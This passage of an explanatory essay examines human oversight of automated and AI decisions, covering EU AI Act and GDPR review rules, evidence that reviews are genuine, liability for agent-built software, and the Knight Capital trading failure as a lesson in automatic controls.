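These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. For the uses listed above, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies following the standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so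 the standards could still make the oversight duty more specific.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them credit. A company can't avoid it by having someone click "approve". The official guidelines, quoted by the Dutch data protection authority in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require more than a "token gesture". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), adds that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the review falls short, the decision counts as solely automated, and the company can make it only under one of a few exceptions.

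A proposed reform may weaken this rule by replacing the ban and its exceptions with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, warns that human intervention could become a formality. The EU's data protection regulators want to keep the ban in principle, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Governments were still negotiating the text in April 2026.

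### Why no law sets a minimum reading time

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the top executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports and the controls behind them. *Your Finance Agent's Bottleneck Is You* (Emani, 2026) gives an example in which a human auditor reviews a finance system's code and the company's controller signs off, though not every company must follow this procedure. If AI agents replaced both the auditor and the controller, it would be unclear who answers for a wrong figure. The executives' certification covers the system of controls, not each entry in the accounts, so their responsibility is more like a manager's than a reviewer's.

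Neither this law nor the European ones set a minimum time for reading each item. A single figure would make little sense for decisions as different as shortlisting a job applicant and shutting down a power station. Article 14 also mainly binds the supplier, who doesn't know how many cases each customer will give a reviewer, and Article 26 leaves customers free to organise their own staff. A reviewer could also meet a ten-minute minimum by leaving the file open without reading it.

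How much time reviewers have still matters. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives an example of advisers who were allowed to override a system's classifications. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, they often couldn't because of heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation. The law firm DLA Piper says that, in the Supervisor's view, a reviewer needs authority, competence, independence, time and information.

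A regulator could detect many sham reviews without setting a minimum review time. Suppose a bank's AI makes 2,000 credit recommendations a week, and five reviewers have 30 hours each to check them. That leaves four and a half minutes per case. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviewers can have properly reviewed at most 600 cases, even if they signed off on all 2,000.

To show that the reviews were real, the bank would need more than a list of who was in charge. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often rely on an organisational chart for this. Better evidence is available, though each kind has a weakness:

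| Evidence | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether the reviewer could have read the case | The file may have been open but unread |
| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer considered this particular case | An AI can write them |
| Share of recommendations overturned | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI | A low share may mean the AI is usually right |
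| What happened after each refusal | Whether the reviewer had real power | Says little about how carefully they read |
| Independent second review of a sample | How many errors the first reviewers missed | Uses scarce expert time |

The last two rows of evidence are the hardest to fake, and a second review makes the overturn rate easier to interpret. If reviewers overturn 0.2% of recommendations, that could mean the AI makes few errors or that the reviewers miss most of them. If experts who can't see the first verdict would overturn 5%, the reviewers are catching at most about 4% of the errors (0.2/5).

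### Selling software that nobody reviewed

StrongDM doesn't claim that a person reads the code from its software factory, so sham review isn't an issue there. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds three other problems with selling such software, and says that "[e]xisting legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work."

The first problem is liability. If an access system fails because of an error that nobody saw, a customer could blame the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or StrongDM itself. The second is disclosure. StrongDM could truthfully tell customers that agents wrote the software, tested it against copies of their services and reached the required satisfaction score. But no standard defines a good enough score, and auditors have no method for judging such a disclosure. The third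 is that vendors still sell AI-built products "as is", with the same contract disclaimers they used when engineers reviewed every line.

The disclosure problem seems the most serious. The company that sold the product is an obvious first candidate for liability, whether or not anyone read the code, although a court might still struggle to decide how much care the company should have taken. The old disclaimers also weaken the argument that human review provides accountability, because if vendors refused to pay for failures in software that people had reviewed, the reviewer's signature was never much use to the customer.

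A vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its test results, such as the satisfaction score or how closely the copied services match the real ones. According to the Stanford analysis, nobody does this yet, because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk. A warranty would give customers someone to claim against, but it wouldn't address the greatest worry in the analysis, that when the software fails, nobody will know why or still have the skills to find out.

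### What happened at Knight Capital

In share trading, people stopped making each decision themselves long before AI agents existed. Brokers' computers split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges too quickly for anyone to approve each one. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million through orders sent this way on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the causes.

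When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent out its orders, a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of that function that counted how many shares had been bought, without retesting the rest. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function on 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them. It made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

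Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff didn't normally read that kind of message. Senior employees then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

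### Limits on trading and who answers for them

An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required automatic controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size outside set bounds, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must keep direct control of these financial limits and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

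Knight broke this rule and paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC also criticised the firm for having no procedure for halting its order system when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system from the market. Exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which pause trading after extreme price moves. Romanchuk and Bondar cite the controls that regulators introduced after the crash of May 2010 as a precedent for AI agents.

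In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He should have certified that its controls did comply, and he didn't notice the difference. The report he relied on contained statements from eight senior employees with a similar mistake. All of them believed that Knight complied. People at every level had signed without the knowledge their signatures implied, but the firm still bore the loss and paid the penalty. The US brokerage regulator now asks firms how they use tests of their controls to support the certificate, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

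The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A second technician could have checked the eight servers, even though nobody could have reviewed four million trades. Trading firms had stopped having people review individual orders, and Knight's mistake was to also skip human review of changes to the software that placed those orders.

### How far the comparison holds

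Trading limits work because every order has a price and a size that a computer can check against a limit. A company can limit some agent actions in the same way, by capping how much an agent pays out, how many emails it sends or how many records it deletes. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a separate gate that would block any serious action outside preset limits and require a person to authorise a restart after a stop. Ahn has not built or tested it.

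A legal brief has no such number. A computer can check that the cases it cites exist and that it is within the court's page limit, but a brief can pass both checks and misstate the law. A team can reduce the damage from a fault by restricting which data a program may reach and how many users get a new version, but those restrictions won't reveal that the program calculates refunds wrongly. Even in trading, limits stop only orders that are too large or too strange, so a thousand bad investments of ordinary size would pass.

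Trading losses also appear within minutes and fall mainly on the firm that caused them, which gives it a strong reason to build good controls. Knight's trading affected other investors too, since prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where it accounted for over half the trading. A badly drafted contract, by contrast, may do no harm until a dispute years later, and the client suffers first. Liability also works only if the firm can pay. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that 45 minutes of trading pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. A three-person software company whose product exposed its customers' files could run out of money long before compensating them all.
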